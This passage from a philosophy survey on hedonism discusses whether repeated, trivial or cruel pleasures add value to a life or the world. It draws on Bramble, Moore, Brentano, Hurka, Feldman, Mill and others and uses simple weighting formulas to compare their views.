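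Bramble himself considers some harder examples. Mary enjoys her coffee every morning, and he sometimes passes a gardenia, breathes in the scent and is glad to be alive. On his view, these pleasures might seem to be worth nothing because they have happened before. He answers that many of them contain something subtly new, and that the rest are useful because they relax us and keep us going until the next new pleasure. But over thirty years, Mary drinks nearly 11,000 cups. Suppose most of them felt exactly alike, and she could have been just as alert and cheerful without enjoying them. She would still seem to have lost something if she had enjoyed only the first.

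Pain is a further problem for Bramble's view. Someone's hundredth identical migraine is surely bad for them, yet if a repeated pleasure adds nothing to a person's well-being, one might expect a repeated pain to do no harm. Bramble could treat pains differently, but he would then have to explain why.

He calls himself a hedonist and thinks that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. But he has given up the universal claim about welfare, because he thinks some pleasures are not good in themselves for the people who have them.

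### Poor lives and small benefits

Law offers a way to keep that claim. He distinguishes whether a life made up largely of some kind of thing would be good from whether one such thing makes a life any better. His examples are scratching and throwing a screwed-up piece of paper into a bin from across the room. He imagines Smith and Jones, whose lives are identical except that Smith gets pleasure from something like this. Law thinks Smith's life is slightly better if both lives are good, and slightly less bad if both are bad.

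Porky's life can be poor even though every afternoon in the sty adds something to it, just as a pinch of salt can improve a stew even though nobody wants a bowl of salt. This matters because most of the famous cases describe whole lives, and people who judge such a life poor often conclude that the pleasures in it are worthless.

Law's example of Smith and Jones also counts against Bramble. Suppose that Smith has hit the bin on 500 earlier afternoons and that it feels exactly the same today. Bramble has to say that Smith gains nothing over Jones, apart from any useful effects. It seems more natural to say that he gains a little, as he did every other time.

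But Law's distinction doesn't help with the oyster example. If each trivial pleasure is worth 1 unit and a good life requires 10,000 units, then 10,000 trivial pleasures are enough for a good life. Anyone who thinks no number would be enough has to deny that the values of pleasures simply add up.

### Can a hedonist explain the difference?

According to van der Deijl, no hedonist can answer the swine objection. In outline, he argues as follows:

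1. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain make any difference to how good a life is for the person living it.
2. Porky has more pleasure than many people whose lives are better for them than his is for him.
3. To allow for this, a hedonist must count some pleasures for less than others of the same size.
4. Nothing about the amount of pleasure can justify the discount. If the reason is that Porky's pleasures lack novelty, affection or beauty, then those things matter as well, and hedonism is false.

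He uses this argument against Mill, Crisp and Bramble, and against Feldman's proposal that pleasures count for less when their objects don't deserve them.

Bramble would reject the last step. He defines hedonism as the view that two beings with the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. His theory fits this definition because whether a pleasure is new depends only on which pleasures came before it. Elsewhere he compares the pleasures in a life to the colours in a painting. A small painting with many bright colours may be more colourful than a huge one with two drab colours. Van der Deijl seems right to reply that a large variety of dishes that taste merely fine may be better than the one dish you enjoy most, but it isn't more pleasurable. Bramble may be entitled to call his theory hedonism, but he still needs to explain why novelty should matter if only pleasure does.

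A hedonist can avoid the argument by denying step 2 and accepting that Porky is doing very well. Heathwood suggests that we notice Porky's lack of dignity, virtue and achievement and mistake it for a lack of well-being. Nelson suggests more generally that we see that friendship and achievement usually bring people pleasure, and come to think them good in themselves. We don't make this mistake about money or medicine because they are obviously means to something else. This explanation is like Smart's story about cheese, except that the association is with pleasure instead of harm. Nelson claims only that the intuition can't refute hedonism while this explanation hasn't been ruled out, not to have shown that the explanation is true.

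Van der Deijl thinks we can recognize the other goods without the example of Porky. Some people with Alzheimer's disease seem to be stuck in a joyful mood, and may feel more pleasure than many healthy people do. But they have lost the ability to understand and connect their experiences, and this doesn't seem to be a loss of pleasure. Nelson could give the same explanation here, since memory and understanding usually bring pleasure too. But it is harder to believe that we are confused about what someone we know has lost to dementia than about a man in a pigsty.

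His own theory is that pleasure and pain determine how well off someone is up to a certain level. Above that level, novelty, self-understanding, compassion and beauty increasingly add value, as long as the experience also contains some pleasure. Porky and the oyster may have lives worth living, but they can't rise above that level, so Haydn's life is better than the oyster's however long the oyster lives.

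Oddly, this implies that if Porky has already reached the limit, another pleasant afternoon does him no good, even if the alternative is feeling nothing. A pluralist who agrees with Law about Smith and Jones could hold instead that each further pleasure adds less than the one before, so that the total approaches the limit without reaching it. Every one of Porky's pleasures would then be good for him, and the oyster's life would still never become as good as Haydn's.

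## Accounts on which the object makes the pleasure bad

An upper limit on what trivial pleasures can add to a life does not make any of them bad. Many people want to judge cruel pleasure more harshly, and say that the world would be slightly better if a torturer enjoyed himself less. They then have to explain how enjoyment can make a day at the beach better but make torture worse. The usual answer is that whether enjoyment is good or bad depends on what the person enjoys.

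### The same enjoyment in good and bad wholes

Moore's explanation in *The Ideal* relies on organic unities, which are wholes that can be worth more or less than the sum of their parts. If one man enjoys his brother's recovery and another enjoys his brother's relapse, their enjoyment is the same, but it forms a good whole with the recovery and a bad one with the relapse.

In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka (2003) distinguishes two ways of understanding organic unities. Suppose two things are worth 5 each on their own but 15 together. Moore thinks each is still worth 5 and the additional 5 belongs to the combination. On the other view, the value of one of the parts rises to 10.

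Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, applies Moore's reading to a case in which John is pleased that Mary is in pain. If John's pleasure has a value of +5, and the whole state, his being pleased at Mary's pain, has a value of −10, the combination must contribute −15. That −15 can't simply be the badness of Mary's pain, because John might be mistaken and Mary might feel fine.

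The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* notes that this reading is compatible with every pleasure being good in itself, since John's pleasure is worth +5 wherever it occurs. But hedonism would still be false, because the −15 is an intrinsic evil other than pain.

Moore holds that intense pain is a great evil by itself, but that intense pleasure by itself is no great good, although it adds a lot to wholes that are already good. If pleasure is worth so little on its own, even a slightly bad combination of pleasure and object is enough to make a cruel enjoyment bad overall.

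### Correct and incorrect love

The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that emotions, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect. On his view, something is good in itself if it is correct to love it, where "love" includes taking pleasure in it. He would not treat a species that loved error and hated insight as merely having different tastes, as people do about olives, because its members would be loving something bad. He also held that correct love is itself good and that love of the bad is itself bad. On this view, a person's delight in an innocent neighbour's bankruptcy is a mistaken feeling, even if it involves no false belief, and is itself bad.

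Moore admired this theory but objected to it in his 1903 review of Brentano's *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. Brentano also held that one thing can be better than another only if it has more good parts or fewer bad ones. A greater pleasure in a beautiful thing is sometimes better than a smaller pleasure in the same thing. Since they differ only in the extra pleasure, the extra pleasure must be good in itself. Moore argues that Brentano must then say that a very great pleasure in something slightly bad is positively good. Moore thinks it is a great evil, and worse than a smaller pleasure in the same thing.

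In the notes to his book, Brentano had an answer that Moore doesn't discuss. He holds that pleasure in the bad is good as pleasure but bad as an incorrect feeling, and that the bad outweighs the good. Both grow in proportion to the feeling's intensity, so a more intense pleasure in the bad is worse overall. Moore's argument depends on the assumption that more pleasure adds only good, but on Brentano's view it also adds incorrectness when the object is bad.

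Brentano had a separate argument that pleasure can't be the only good. Conee reconstructs it at length, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Every pleasure is a pleasure in something.
2. That something may be another pleasure, but the series can't go on for ever. It must end in something that isn't a pleasure.
3. Pleasure in something unworthy of love is itself unworthy of love.
4. Suppose that only pleasures are worthy of love. Then whatever comes at the end of the series is unworthy. By step 3, so is the pleasure in it, so is the pleasure in that pleasure, and so on back to the start.
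5. So if only pleasures were worthy of love, nothing would be. If pleasure is good, something else must be good too.

For example, a woman enjoys remembering how much she enjoyed a swim. The earlier pleasure was in the cool water, and the series ends there.

Conee accepts the first two steps but thinks the argument fails at the third. If step 3 means that a pleasure is good only if its object is intrinsically good, then a scientist's delight at discovering a wonder drug isn't good, since the discovery is good only for what it leads to. Conee sees no reason for a hedonist, or anyone else, to accept this. If step 3 means only that pleasure in something intrinsically *bad* isn't good, it is easier to believe, but the argument still fails because a series can end in something neutral, such as cool water.

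So Brentano's argument does not refute the sole-good claim. The weaker version of step 3 would refute the universal claim, since people do sometimes enjoy intrinsic evils. But Brentano's argument gives no support for that step, and Conee thinks a hedonist should ask for a proof.

### Ross and innocent pleasure

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that pleasure is good unless something spoils it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he counted only innocent pleasure as good, which excludes undeserved pleasure and pleasure taken in lust, in cruelty or in other people's misfortunes. A pleasure can therefore fail to be good because the person doesn't deserve it or because it expresses a bad disposition. Only the second reason has much to do with the object. A murderer's pleasure in an ice cream has a harmless object, but Ross could still object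 that the murderer doesn't deserve it. He has no such objection to an innocent man's pleasure in counting blades of grass.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that anything good for its own sake is good because of what it is like in itself. He changed his mind about pleasure in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). There he said that virtue and intellectual activity are good in themselves and deserve admiration, but that pleasure is good only in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in it. This helps him explain why cruel pleasures are not good, since it isn't right for anyone to take satisfaction in a torturer's pleasure.

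The new theory has the odd consequence that a person's own pleasure, however innocent, isn't good from that person's point of view, because Ross thought that it isn't right to take satisfaction in one's own pleasure. The encyclopedia's entry objects that nothing seems wrong with being glad of one's own happy childhood. In a book on Kant, Ross eventually returned to his earlier position.

### Loving an evil

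Hurka finds a simple pattern in what these philosophers say about attitudes. If we assume that pleasure is good and pain is bad, four rules cover everything else:

| | Object is good | Object is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Loving it | Good (joy at a friend's pleasure) | Bad (malice) |
| Hating it | Bad (envy) | Good (compassion) |

An attitude is good when it matches the value of its object and bad when it clashes with that value. This also applies to attitudes toward other attitudes. Malice is bad, so it is bad to enjoy someone else's malice and good to be disgusted by it. Moore concentrated almost entirely on enjoyment, but Hurka thinks that "love" should also include wanting a thing and pursuing it. So wishing that someone would suffer is bad even if the wish never comes true.

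The rules explain why cruel pleasures and trivial ones seem to go wrong in different ways. A blade of grass is neither good nor bad, so none of the four rules applies to someone who enjoys counting it, and his enjoyment is good simply as pleasure. Anyone who thinks it is worth less than an equal enjoyment of music needs another explanation for the difference.

On Hurka's account, a malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and bad as love of an evil. Hurka argues that the simpler rule, that pleasure is good unless its object is bad, is circular, using a case with three people that Hiller retells. Ann is enjoying something, Ben is pained by her enjoyment out of envy, and Carl is delighted by Ben's pain. Carl's delight is bad if Ben's envy is bad, and Ben's envy is bad if Ann's enjoyment is good. But to know whether Ann's enjoyment is good, we must know whether its object is bad, so we need the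 rule about malice before we have finished stating it.

Hiller avoids the circularity by starting with pleasures that aren't about anyone's pleasure or pain. If Ann is enjoying a warm bath, her pleasure is good, so Ben's envy is bad, and so is Carl's delight. This works unless Ann's pleasure is about Ben's pain or Carl's delight, which Hiller calls a practical impossibility. Such loops may be possible, since two lovers can each be pleased that the other is pleased, but we can usually trace their happiness back to something simpler. Hurka's circularity argument therefore doesn't rule out the view that malicious pleasure is not good in any way.

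### How much the object takes away

To compare these views, suppose that a pleasure of amount *p* adds *p* to the value of a situation, and that delight in something evil subtracts *k* times as much. The total is then

*V* = *p* − *kp* = (1 − *k*)*p*.

This is the value of the delight alone, and any real pain the victim feels has to be counted separately. The numbers only illustrate the structure. The labels are Zimmerman's names for three ways a whole can "defeat" the value of a part, an idea he takes from Roderick Chisholm.

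| *k* | Zimmerman's label | Value when *p* = 50 | Effect of 10 more units of pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mitigation | +25 | Better by 5 |
| 1 | Nullification | 0 | None |
| 1.5 | Inversion | −25 | Worse by 5 |

Moore needs *k* to be above 1, since he thinks that adding pleasure to a cruel state of mind always makes the whole worse. Broad and Brentano need this too, since Broad says that malice is worse in proportion to how pleasant it is, and Brentano says that the bad in such a pleasure outweighs the good. Zimmerman takes it for granted that schadenfreude is positively evil.

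Ross's claim that only innocent pleasure is good rules out any *k* below 1. His views about virtue suggest a much higher figure. He thought that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue", and apparently that one more small sin makes the world worse even if it brings a vast amount of pleasure. If the disposition behind a cruel pleasure is bad to the same degree, no finite *k* is high enough. This is hard to believe in cases of minor malice, such as when a man smirks because his rival has missed a bus.

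Hurka's rule that loving an evil is evil doesn't specify how evil the love is, so it requires only that *k* be above 0. But he adds that an attitude always has less value, good or bad, than its object. Drawing on a remark of Moore's about compassion, he argues that if one person's compassion could outweigh another's pain, it would be good for people to suffer so that others could pity them.

This limit has an awkward result when applied to malice. Suppose a dentist gets 50 units of pleasure from a patient's pain of 10 units, and that pleasure and pain count equally. The evil of enjoying that pain must be less than 10, so the dentist's delight is worth more than 50 − 10 = +40. In general, *kp* must be less than the pain *q*, so *k* can be above 1 only if the victim's pain is greater than the sadist's pleasure. Someone who accepts the limit could avoid this result by counting pain for much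 more than pleasure, as Moore did, an idea Hurka finds appealing. If each unit of pain were ten times as bad as a unit of pleasure is good, the patient's pain would count for 100 and the dentist's delight could easily be bad overall.

The formula is also too simple because it treats *k* as a constant. According to *The Ideal*, cruelty gets worse both as the enjoyment increases and as its object becomes more evil. A better formula would let *k* rise with the object's badness, perhaps from 0.5 for a stubbed toe to 1.5 for agony. A little schadenfreude would then be good on balance and delight in torture would be bad, which is probably close to what most people think.

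### Can the feeling be separated from the attitude?

Even if John's pleasure at Mary's pain is bad overall, there might still be a good feeling in it, which he happens to have together with a bad attitude. If so, the claim that every pleasure is good in itself is true of the feeling.

Chappell's *Conscientious Sadism* discusses sadists who want people to suffer but refrain from causing it out of duty. He thinks the pleasant feel of an experience isn't bad in itself, whatever causes it. The feel of the sadists' pleasure might therefore be good in itself if it can be separated from the bad desire behind it, but he doubts that it can be.

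Whether a pleasure's object can make it bad depends on what pleasure is. On a felt-quality theory like Moore's, a drug could give a sadist exactly the same feeling while he thinks about his tax return as he gets from thinking about suffering. It would be strange if the feeling were good in the first case and bad in the second. On Feldman's theory, the sadist's pleasure consists in being pleased *that someone is suffering*, so without that thought there is nothing left to call good.

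Conee supports the second kind of theory by arguing that there are no "pure pleasure qualities", because we can imagine having any pleasant sensation without liking it. For example, we would stop enjoying a delicious tingle if we knew it was a sure sign that we were about to die horribly. Someone who thinks pleasure is a felt quality could reply that the tingle would still be pleasant but that terror would overwhelm it.

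The formula still makes sense if the feeling and the attitude can't be separated. Conee adopts Broad's idea of hedonic tone, a quality that is present to some degree whenever anyone takes pleasure in anything. The tone can have an amount even if it can't exist on its own, just as a runner has a certain speed even though speed can't exist without something that moves. Hurka likewise thinks that Moore was wrong to divide an attitude into a thought plus an emotion, because the emotion's object makes it the emotion it is. But he can count the single state twice, once as a pleasure and once as love of an evil.

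Zimmerman thinks the first step in this double counting is mistaken. If John's being pleased were good, it would be fitting to welcome it for its own sake, and Zimmerman sees nothing to celebrate when someone gloats. But he doesn't think it fitting to deplore John's being pleased or to be indifferent to it either, because "John is pleased" might equally describe an innocent pleasure. He concludes that this state on its own has no value at all, not even neutral value, and that we can't evaluate John's pleasure until we know what he is pleased about.

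This creates a small puzzle about double counting. Suppose that John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. If his being pleased at her pain is worth −10, then his being pleased at her pain while sitting is presumably also worth −10, and so is his being pleased at her pain while smoking a cigar. If we added up all these states, each extra detail in the description would make John's gloating worse. Zimmerman therefore counts only basic states, which contain no smaller state with a value of its own. Here the basic state is John's being pleased at Mary's pain, so his sitting and smoking don't change the total.

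His proposal doesn't give a hedonist a reason to give up hedonism, since he assumes that schadenfreude is bad. He also points out that a hedonist can use the same method. On a simple version of hedonism, the basic state is that John is pleased with an intensity of 5 for 10 units of time. This state is worth 5 × 10 = +50, and neither Mary's pain nor the cigar affects the value of his pleasure.

Another way to avoid calling John's pleasure good is to say that its own value depends on context. Dancy (2003) argues in *Are there organic unities?* that even intrinsic value can vary in this way. On this view John's pleasure might be worth +5 in other circumstances and −10 here. Moore reaches the same total by keeping the pleasure at +5 and adding −15. The claim that every pleasure is good in itself is therefore false on Dancy's reading but may be true on Moore's. Dancy supports his view by appealing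 to a link between values and reasons. *Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore's fixed values partly by appealing to a link of the same sort, which Dancy also accepts.

We can try to test whether a pleasure or pain is good or bad in some way by asking whether we have reason to cause or prevent it. Hiller reports Hurka's observation that we sometimes hide our injuries from friends to spare them the pain of sympathizing. So sympathetic pain seems to be bad in one way even if it is good in another. If malicious pleasure is good in one way, we should have at least a weak reason to tell a malicious man about his enemy's misfortune, provided that telling him harms no one. Most people would probably say they have no such reason. Some might think telling him is kind, but that concerns whether the pleasure is good for him, not whether it makes the world better. Most people's answer favours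 the view that malicious pleasure isn't good in any way, though perhaps only slightly, because a very weak reason is easy to overlook.

### Do organic unities fit any verdict?

A hedonist who shares Smart's distrust of intuitions about cruelty can object that an appeal to organic unities explains nothing, because we can always find a value for the combination that fits our verdict about the whole. In the case of John and Mary, we got −15 for the combination by subtracting +5 from −10, and the −10 was simply our verdict that his gloating is bad. If we had judged the gloating to be worth +3, the combination would have been worth −2.

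The complaint against the bare principle is fair, and Moore's use of the principle in *The Ideal* does little to answer it. He says that enjoying an evil is worse if we know it is evil. "Strangely", he adds, it is also worse if we mistakenly think it is good. But when someone hates a good thing, mistaking it for something bad makes the hatred *less* bad. Each of these judgments may be right, but Moore gives no rule that would have let us predict them.

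The best reply is that the value of organic unities can follow rules. Some Idealist philosophers before Moore thought that nobody could calculate value systematically if it depended on how things are related, and Hurka credits Moore with showing that they were wrong. For example, given that pleasure is good and pain bad, the four rules about love and hate determine whether malice, envy and compassion are good or bad attitudes, and we can't adjust one answer without changing a rule that affects many others. Likewise, under the formula, someone who sets *k* at 1.5 because a delight of 50 in an evil seems to be worth −25 must also say that a delight of 60 in the same evil is worth −30.

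The size of *k* is still up to us, but hedonists also get to choose a number. Conee allowed them to count pain for twice as much as pleasure, or more, so they can decide how much suffering it takes to outweigh a sadist's enjoyment.

A more serious difficulty is that these accounts let us choose how to describe the object. A commenter on Chappell's post mentions people who play pranks on their friends and enjoy the friends' discomfort. This seems much less bad than sadism, and a defender of Hurka's rules might say that the object of the enjoyment is the joke. But if we can redescribe the object whenever a rule has an implication we dislike, the rules don't constrain us very much. We can often find out what somebody is enjoying by asking what would spoil it. If the prankster finds the prank just as funny when the friend turns out to have loved it, he was not enjoying the friend's discomfort.

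## Weighting a pleasure by what its object deserves

Moore and Hurka reject hedonism partly because of cruel pleasures, while Smart and Conee keep it and try to explain away our reactions to such pleasures. Other hedonists revise the theory to make its verdicts easier to accept. They still say that only pleasure is good, but they allow equal amounts of it to differ in value.

### Mill's better pleasures

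Mill made the first major attempt at such a weighting. In *Utilitarianism* he called it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we judge everything else by quality as well. He proposed that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, doubts that nearly everyone would choose art and poetry over beer and sex if the pleasures were equally intense and long-lasting.

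Sarch turns Mill's view into a formula in which a pleasure's value is its intensity times its duration times its quality. If reading Plato and skimming stones each give pleasure with an intensity of 10 and a duration of 20, but reading Plato has a quality rating of 3 and skimming stones has a rating of 1, the pleasure of reading Plato is worth 600 and that of skimming stones is worth 200.

The British idealist F. H. Bradley thought that Mill abandoned hedonism when he called some pleasures "higher". If a higher pleasure is just a larger one, quality adds nothing to quantity, and if it is higher in some other way, something besides pleasure matters. Moore made the same charge, arguing that Mill's view implies that something not present in all pleasures "is also good as an end".

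Fletcher replies that Bradley and Moore confuse what has value with what affects the amount of that value. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure someone gets from reading Plato. Bradley and Moore treat Mill as adding a bonus *b* for the reading, so that the total value is *p* + *b*. Reading Plato without enjoying it would then be worth *b*. But if quality is a multiplier *q*, the total value is *q* × *p*, which is zero when there is no pleasure. Mill can therefore say that reading Plato without enjoyment is no better than skimming stones without enjoyment.

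A multiplier of this kind isn't odd. Length makes a pleasure better even though it isn't good in itself, since a long toothache is no better than a short one. But unlike length and intensity, quality isn't a measure of how much pleasure there is.

Fletcher admits that this doesn't give us a reason to accept the idea. A hedonist could insist that quality simply affects value, as intensity does, but nearly everyone already agrees that intensity matters, whereas quality is "somewhat mysterious". The pleasures Mill ranks higher don't seem to feel superior, and it isn't clear why the pleasure of poetry should be better than an equal pleasure in skittles.

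### Putting the object inside the pleasure

Fred Feldman objects to ranking pleasures by their causes, for example by placing pleasures caused by thinking above pleasures caused by eating. He argues that intrinsic value has to depend on what a thing is like in itself, and a pleasure's cause is outside it. If pleasures were instead ranked by how they feel, a man's delight at his neighbour's bankruptcy could get the same rating as his delight at his neighbour's recovery, because the two could feel exactly alike.

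Feldman (2004) avoids both problems in *Pleasure and the good life* with his attitudinal theory of pleasure. On this theory, the neighbour's bankruptcy is part of the man's pleasure, so a theory of value can take it into account without appealing to anything outside the pleasure.

Feldman grants that this takes "a certain amount of conceptual leeway". Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, suspects that it takes too much. Using the word "desk" for a desk and the phone on it wouldn't show that phones are parts of desks, and Feldman may likewise have just given the name "pleasure" to a pleasure plus something else. Berkovski doesn't consider this objection conclusive, and it is less worrying if the pleasure contains only the *thought* of the bankruptcy, since even Smart's deluded sadist has the thought of someone in torment.

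### How the weights work

Feldman calls the resulting theory Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism. States of affairs differ in how far they deserve our enjoyment. A friend's recovery deserves it, a stranger's agony doesn't, and the number of blades of grass on a lawn may deserve it only slightly. If *w* is the weight that an object earns in this way, then a pleasure of amount *p* has the value

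*V* = *w* × *p*.

The table shows the value of a pleasure of 50 units at four weights. It also shows the total for a case of torture in which the torturer gets this pleasure and the victim suffers 100 units of pain. Without the pleasure, the total would be −100.

| Weight | Value of the pleasure | Total for the torture | Is the pleasure good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −50 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 5 | −95 | Yes |
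| 0 | 0 | −100 | No |
| −1 | −50 | −150 | No, it is bad |

Counting the pleasure in full and then subtracting *k* times as much, because it is love of an evil, gives the same total as weighting the pleasure by *w* if *w* = 1 − *k*. A weight of 0.1 matches a *k* of 0.9, and a weight of −1 matches a *k* of 2. But Hurka thinks the torturer's state contains some good and some evil, while on the weighted theory it contains only a pleasure that is worth more or less than its size suggests.

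If every pleasure is good, every weight must be above zero. Commentators describe the range of weights Feldman allows differently. Berkovski says that on Feldman's theory the pleasure of a vicious act will be "minimal or negative". Fanciullo, in a dissertation on well-being, says Feldman suggested a theory much like Fanciullo's own "objective hedonism", on which even pleasure in torture has some positive value. Weights of 1 and 0.1 fit both descriptions. A weight of −1 fits only Berkovski's, and the same is probably true of 0.

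Fanciullo argues against giving any pleasure a weight of zero or less by comparing never existing with a life spent feeling one pleasure, at its most intense, for ever. He thinks the life would be better for the person living it, whatever the pleasure was taken in, and that the best explanation is that every moment of the pleasure is at least slightly good. Moore similarly compares a universe of cruel minds with no universe at all, but Fanciullo asks only what is good for the person, so Moore could accept his answer and still prefer no universe.

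Sarch suggests that a view of Derek Parfit's uses only the weights 1 and 0. Pleasures in things such as knowledge, love and beauty count in full, and all other pleasures count for nothing. Fanciullo points out that on theories of this kind, a life whose only pleasures were in other things would be no better than no life at all. Someone whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass might reasonably think their life was better than that.

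According to Fanciullo, Feldman offers the desert-adjusted theory to people who find it more attractive than he does, and ultimately rejects it. Sarch, whose dissertation Feldman supervised, instead treats the theory as Feldman's own. Feldman thinks that well-being depends simply on how intense our pleasures are and how long they last. He suspects that people who look down on base pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto those who enjoy them. Rachels also rejects the distinction between higher and lower pleasures, and holds that pleasures have value even when people take them in bad objects.

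Feldman does accept a different adjustment for desert when he compares whole worlds, one that depends on whether the *person* deserves the pleasure, not on whether the object deserves to please anyone. A generous dentist may deserve a great deal of pleasure, although a patient's pain is a poor thing to take pleasure in. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) distinguishes and rejects three versions of this adjustment, based on how well what people get fits what they deserve, on how much they deserve, or on both. Its criticisms don't automatically apply to weights for objects.

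### Is it still hedonism?

To use the theory, we must decide what makes one object more deserving than another. Berkovski thinks the answer must come from outside hedonism. Suppose you get 50 units of pleasure from a friend's recovery and I get 50 from a rival's downfall, and your pleasure has the higher weight. Because the amounts are equal, something else, such as health or kindness, must explain the difference in weight. Pleasure is then no longer the only source of value. Bradley made the same objection to Mill's ranking of pleasures by quality.

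Feldman insists that his theories are all forms of hedonism, because in each of them the basic things that have value are still pleasures and pains. On the weighted theory, as on Fletcher's version of Mill, a friend's recovery has no value if nobody enjoys it, however much it deserves to be enjoyed.

Berkovski replies that the theory differs only in name from a moderate *anti*-hedonism, which he finds in Aristotle. Both theories allow that a virtuous man who suffers one misfortune after another still gains some well-being from his virtuous acts, since he takes pleasure in them, and that his misfortunes may outweigh this gain. If the theories agree about every case and for the same reasons, it hardly matters which one we call hedonism.

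But they don't have to agree about lives without any pleasure. Sarch objects to the weighted theories because he thinks a successful life could be worth living to some small extent even if the person never enjoyed anything. A weighted hedonist has to disagree, because *w* × 0 = 0 whatever *w* is. Fanciullo sides with the hedonist, and thinks that knowing that 6 + 10 = 16 does a person no good in itself if they are completely indifferent to knowing it. A pluralist who counts unenjoyed knowledge or success as good can side with Sarch.

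The critics have a better case if hedonism is also supposed to explain *why* things are good. Bentham thought that pleasure makes a life or a world better simply by being pleasure, so there is no need to ask whether its object deserves it. A hedonist who weights pleasures by what their objects deserve needs a standard that the amount of pleasure can't supply.

This standard may undermine the claim that nothing except pleasure is good. Brentano held that a thing is good if it is correct to love it. If he is right, and a sunset deserves our enjoyment, then the sunset is good whether or not anyone sees it. A weighted hedonist therefore has to say that something can deserve enjoyment without being good, and it is unclear what "deserve" would then mean.

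Hedonism supplies part of the standard for judging cruel pleasures, because if pain is bad, it seems a poor thing to enjoy. But the badness of pain gives no reason to rank music above grass as an object of pleasure. Even for cruelty, the hedonist also needs the principle that pleasures ought to suit their objects, which isn't about how much pleasure or pain there is.

### Choosing the numbers

Even if we accept weights, we need a reason to give a malicious pleasure a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.3, and usually the only reason is that 0.1 gives the right result. Someone who thinks that enjoying *King Lear* is five times as good as getting equal pleasure from breaking crockery can set the weights at 1 and 0.2, and someone with the opposite view can swap them.

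Fletcher credits Feldman with the point that it isn't enough for a theory of quality to give the intuitively right ranking of Plato and stone-skimming. Similarly, weighting pleasures by desert explains why one is better than another only if we have some reason, apart from the ranking, to think that its object is more deserving.

Feldman argues that some theories usually thought to be anti-hedonistic are equivalent to forms of hedonism, and Berkovski reports that Feldman welcomes this "plasticity". It is a good answer to critics who say that no hedonist can accept the usual verdicts about base and cruel pleasures. But it doesn't show which form of hedonism is true, and Feldman's own preference for counting only intensity and duration suggests that he recognizes this.

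Choosing a weight commits us to particular comparisons. If malicious pleasure has a weight of 0.1, then 500 units of it are worth 500 × 0.1 = 50, as much as 50 units of pleasure in a friend's recovery. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can lower the weight, or let it shrink as the amount of pleasure grows. But each such change makes it seem more as though we are merely choosing weights to fit verdicts we have already reached.

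The problem gets worse if we use several kinds of weight at once. Feldman also considers a theory on which a pleasure is worth less if its object isn't real. Berkovski illustrates this with a tennis fan who is thrilled to have shaken Roger Federer's hand but actually shook a lookalike's. Suppose the weight is 0.1 for unreal objects and −1 for agony. If Smart's deluded sadist gets 50 units of delight from torments that nobody suffers, his delight is worth 50 × 0.1 × −1 = −5. The same delight in real agony would be worth −50. Moore thought the two states of mind were equally odious. Someone who agrees with him could apply the 0.1 weight to handshakes and not to cruelty, but would need a reason for the exception.

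Berkovski asks for reasons of this kind when he criticizes L. W. Sumner's related theory, which holds that a happy person must also be informed and autonomous to be doing well. He thinks that if several factors affect well-being, a theory should explain why they all do. A hedonist who counts only amounts of pleasure and pain has little to explain here, which is one of hedonism's main attractions. Every new weight makes the theory less simple.

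### More delight in the same pain

A hedonist can't easily accept Moore's judgment that more delight in the same suffering makes things worse, even if the hedonist can choose any weight for the pleasure. If a torturer's pleasure rises from 10 to 60, the situation improves by 50 at a weight of 1, improves by 5 at a weight of 0.1, and stays the same at a weight of 0, so it gets worse only if the weight is negative.

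Berkovski finds a rule in Aristotle that weights a pleasure by the worth of the activity it is taken in. Pleasure in a good activity gets a weight above 1, pleasure in a trifling one between 0 and 1, and pleasure in a bad one below 0. To explain the rule, Berkovski says it is bad enough if a torturer causes pain, but "much worse" if he also gets intense pleasure from it.

A hedonist could adopt this rule and still say that only pleasures and pains have value, but some pleasures would then be bad in themselves. Fletcher's definition of hedonism requires every pleasure to have positive value, so it rules out both bad pleasures and pleasures with a weight of zero.

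Hedonists who refuse to use negative weights have to explain away Moore's judgment, as Smart tried to do, but a low weight leaves them less to explain. At full weight, they must persuade us that 50 more units of a torturer's delight are a large improvement. At 0.1, the improvement is small. A critic who allows a weight of zero needs to persuade us only that the extra delight makes no difference. People might well mistake a worthless pleasure for a bad one when it comes with a vicious character and a suffering victim.

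Chappell is inclined to switch off the pleasure of a crowd of malicious sadists, even though their victim would suffer just as much. This favours a negative weight, because with a weight of zero we would have no reason to care whether the sadists felt the pleasure. Feldman's suspicion about projected tastes doesn't explain this reaction very well. People who pity Porky in his pigsty may be imagining how little they would enjoy it themselves, but people who want to switch off the sadists' pleasure know that the sadists are enjoying themselves.

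## Whether the sadist benefits and whether the benefit can offset the harm

Suppose that switching off the pleasure of Chappell's crowd of sadists would make the world better. The sadists would still lose an enjoyable afternoon, and would seemingly be worse off for it. So whether cruel pleasure is good for the person who has it is a separate question from whether it makes the world better. If it does benefit sadists, we also need to ask whether that benefit can offset any of the victim's suffering.

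Law points out that many objections to utilitarianism assume that sadists benefit. Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce, so it would be convenient for them if sadists gained nothing, because there would then be no benefit to weigh against the victim's pain.

### Self-respect

The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre defends utilitarianism by denying this assumption. Law sets out his argument in four steps:

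1. Well-being requires self-respect.
2. Self-respect requires respect for others.
3. Anyone who gets satisfaction from another person's suffering fails to respect others.
4. So a gain in sadistic satisfaction can't be a gain in well-being.

Step 2 rests on the idea that we share our humanity with other people. A Roman who thinks it is fine to throw a slave to the lions for fun must think being human doesn't count for much, and he is human too. Scarre thinks this applies even to Smart's deluded sadist, who hurts nobody, because a taste for cruelty is enough to demean the person who has it.

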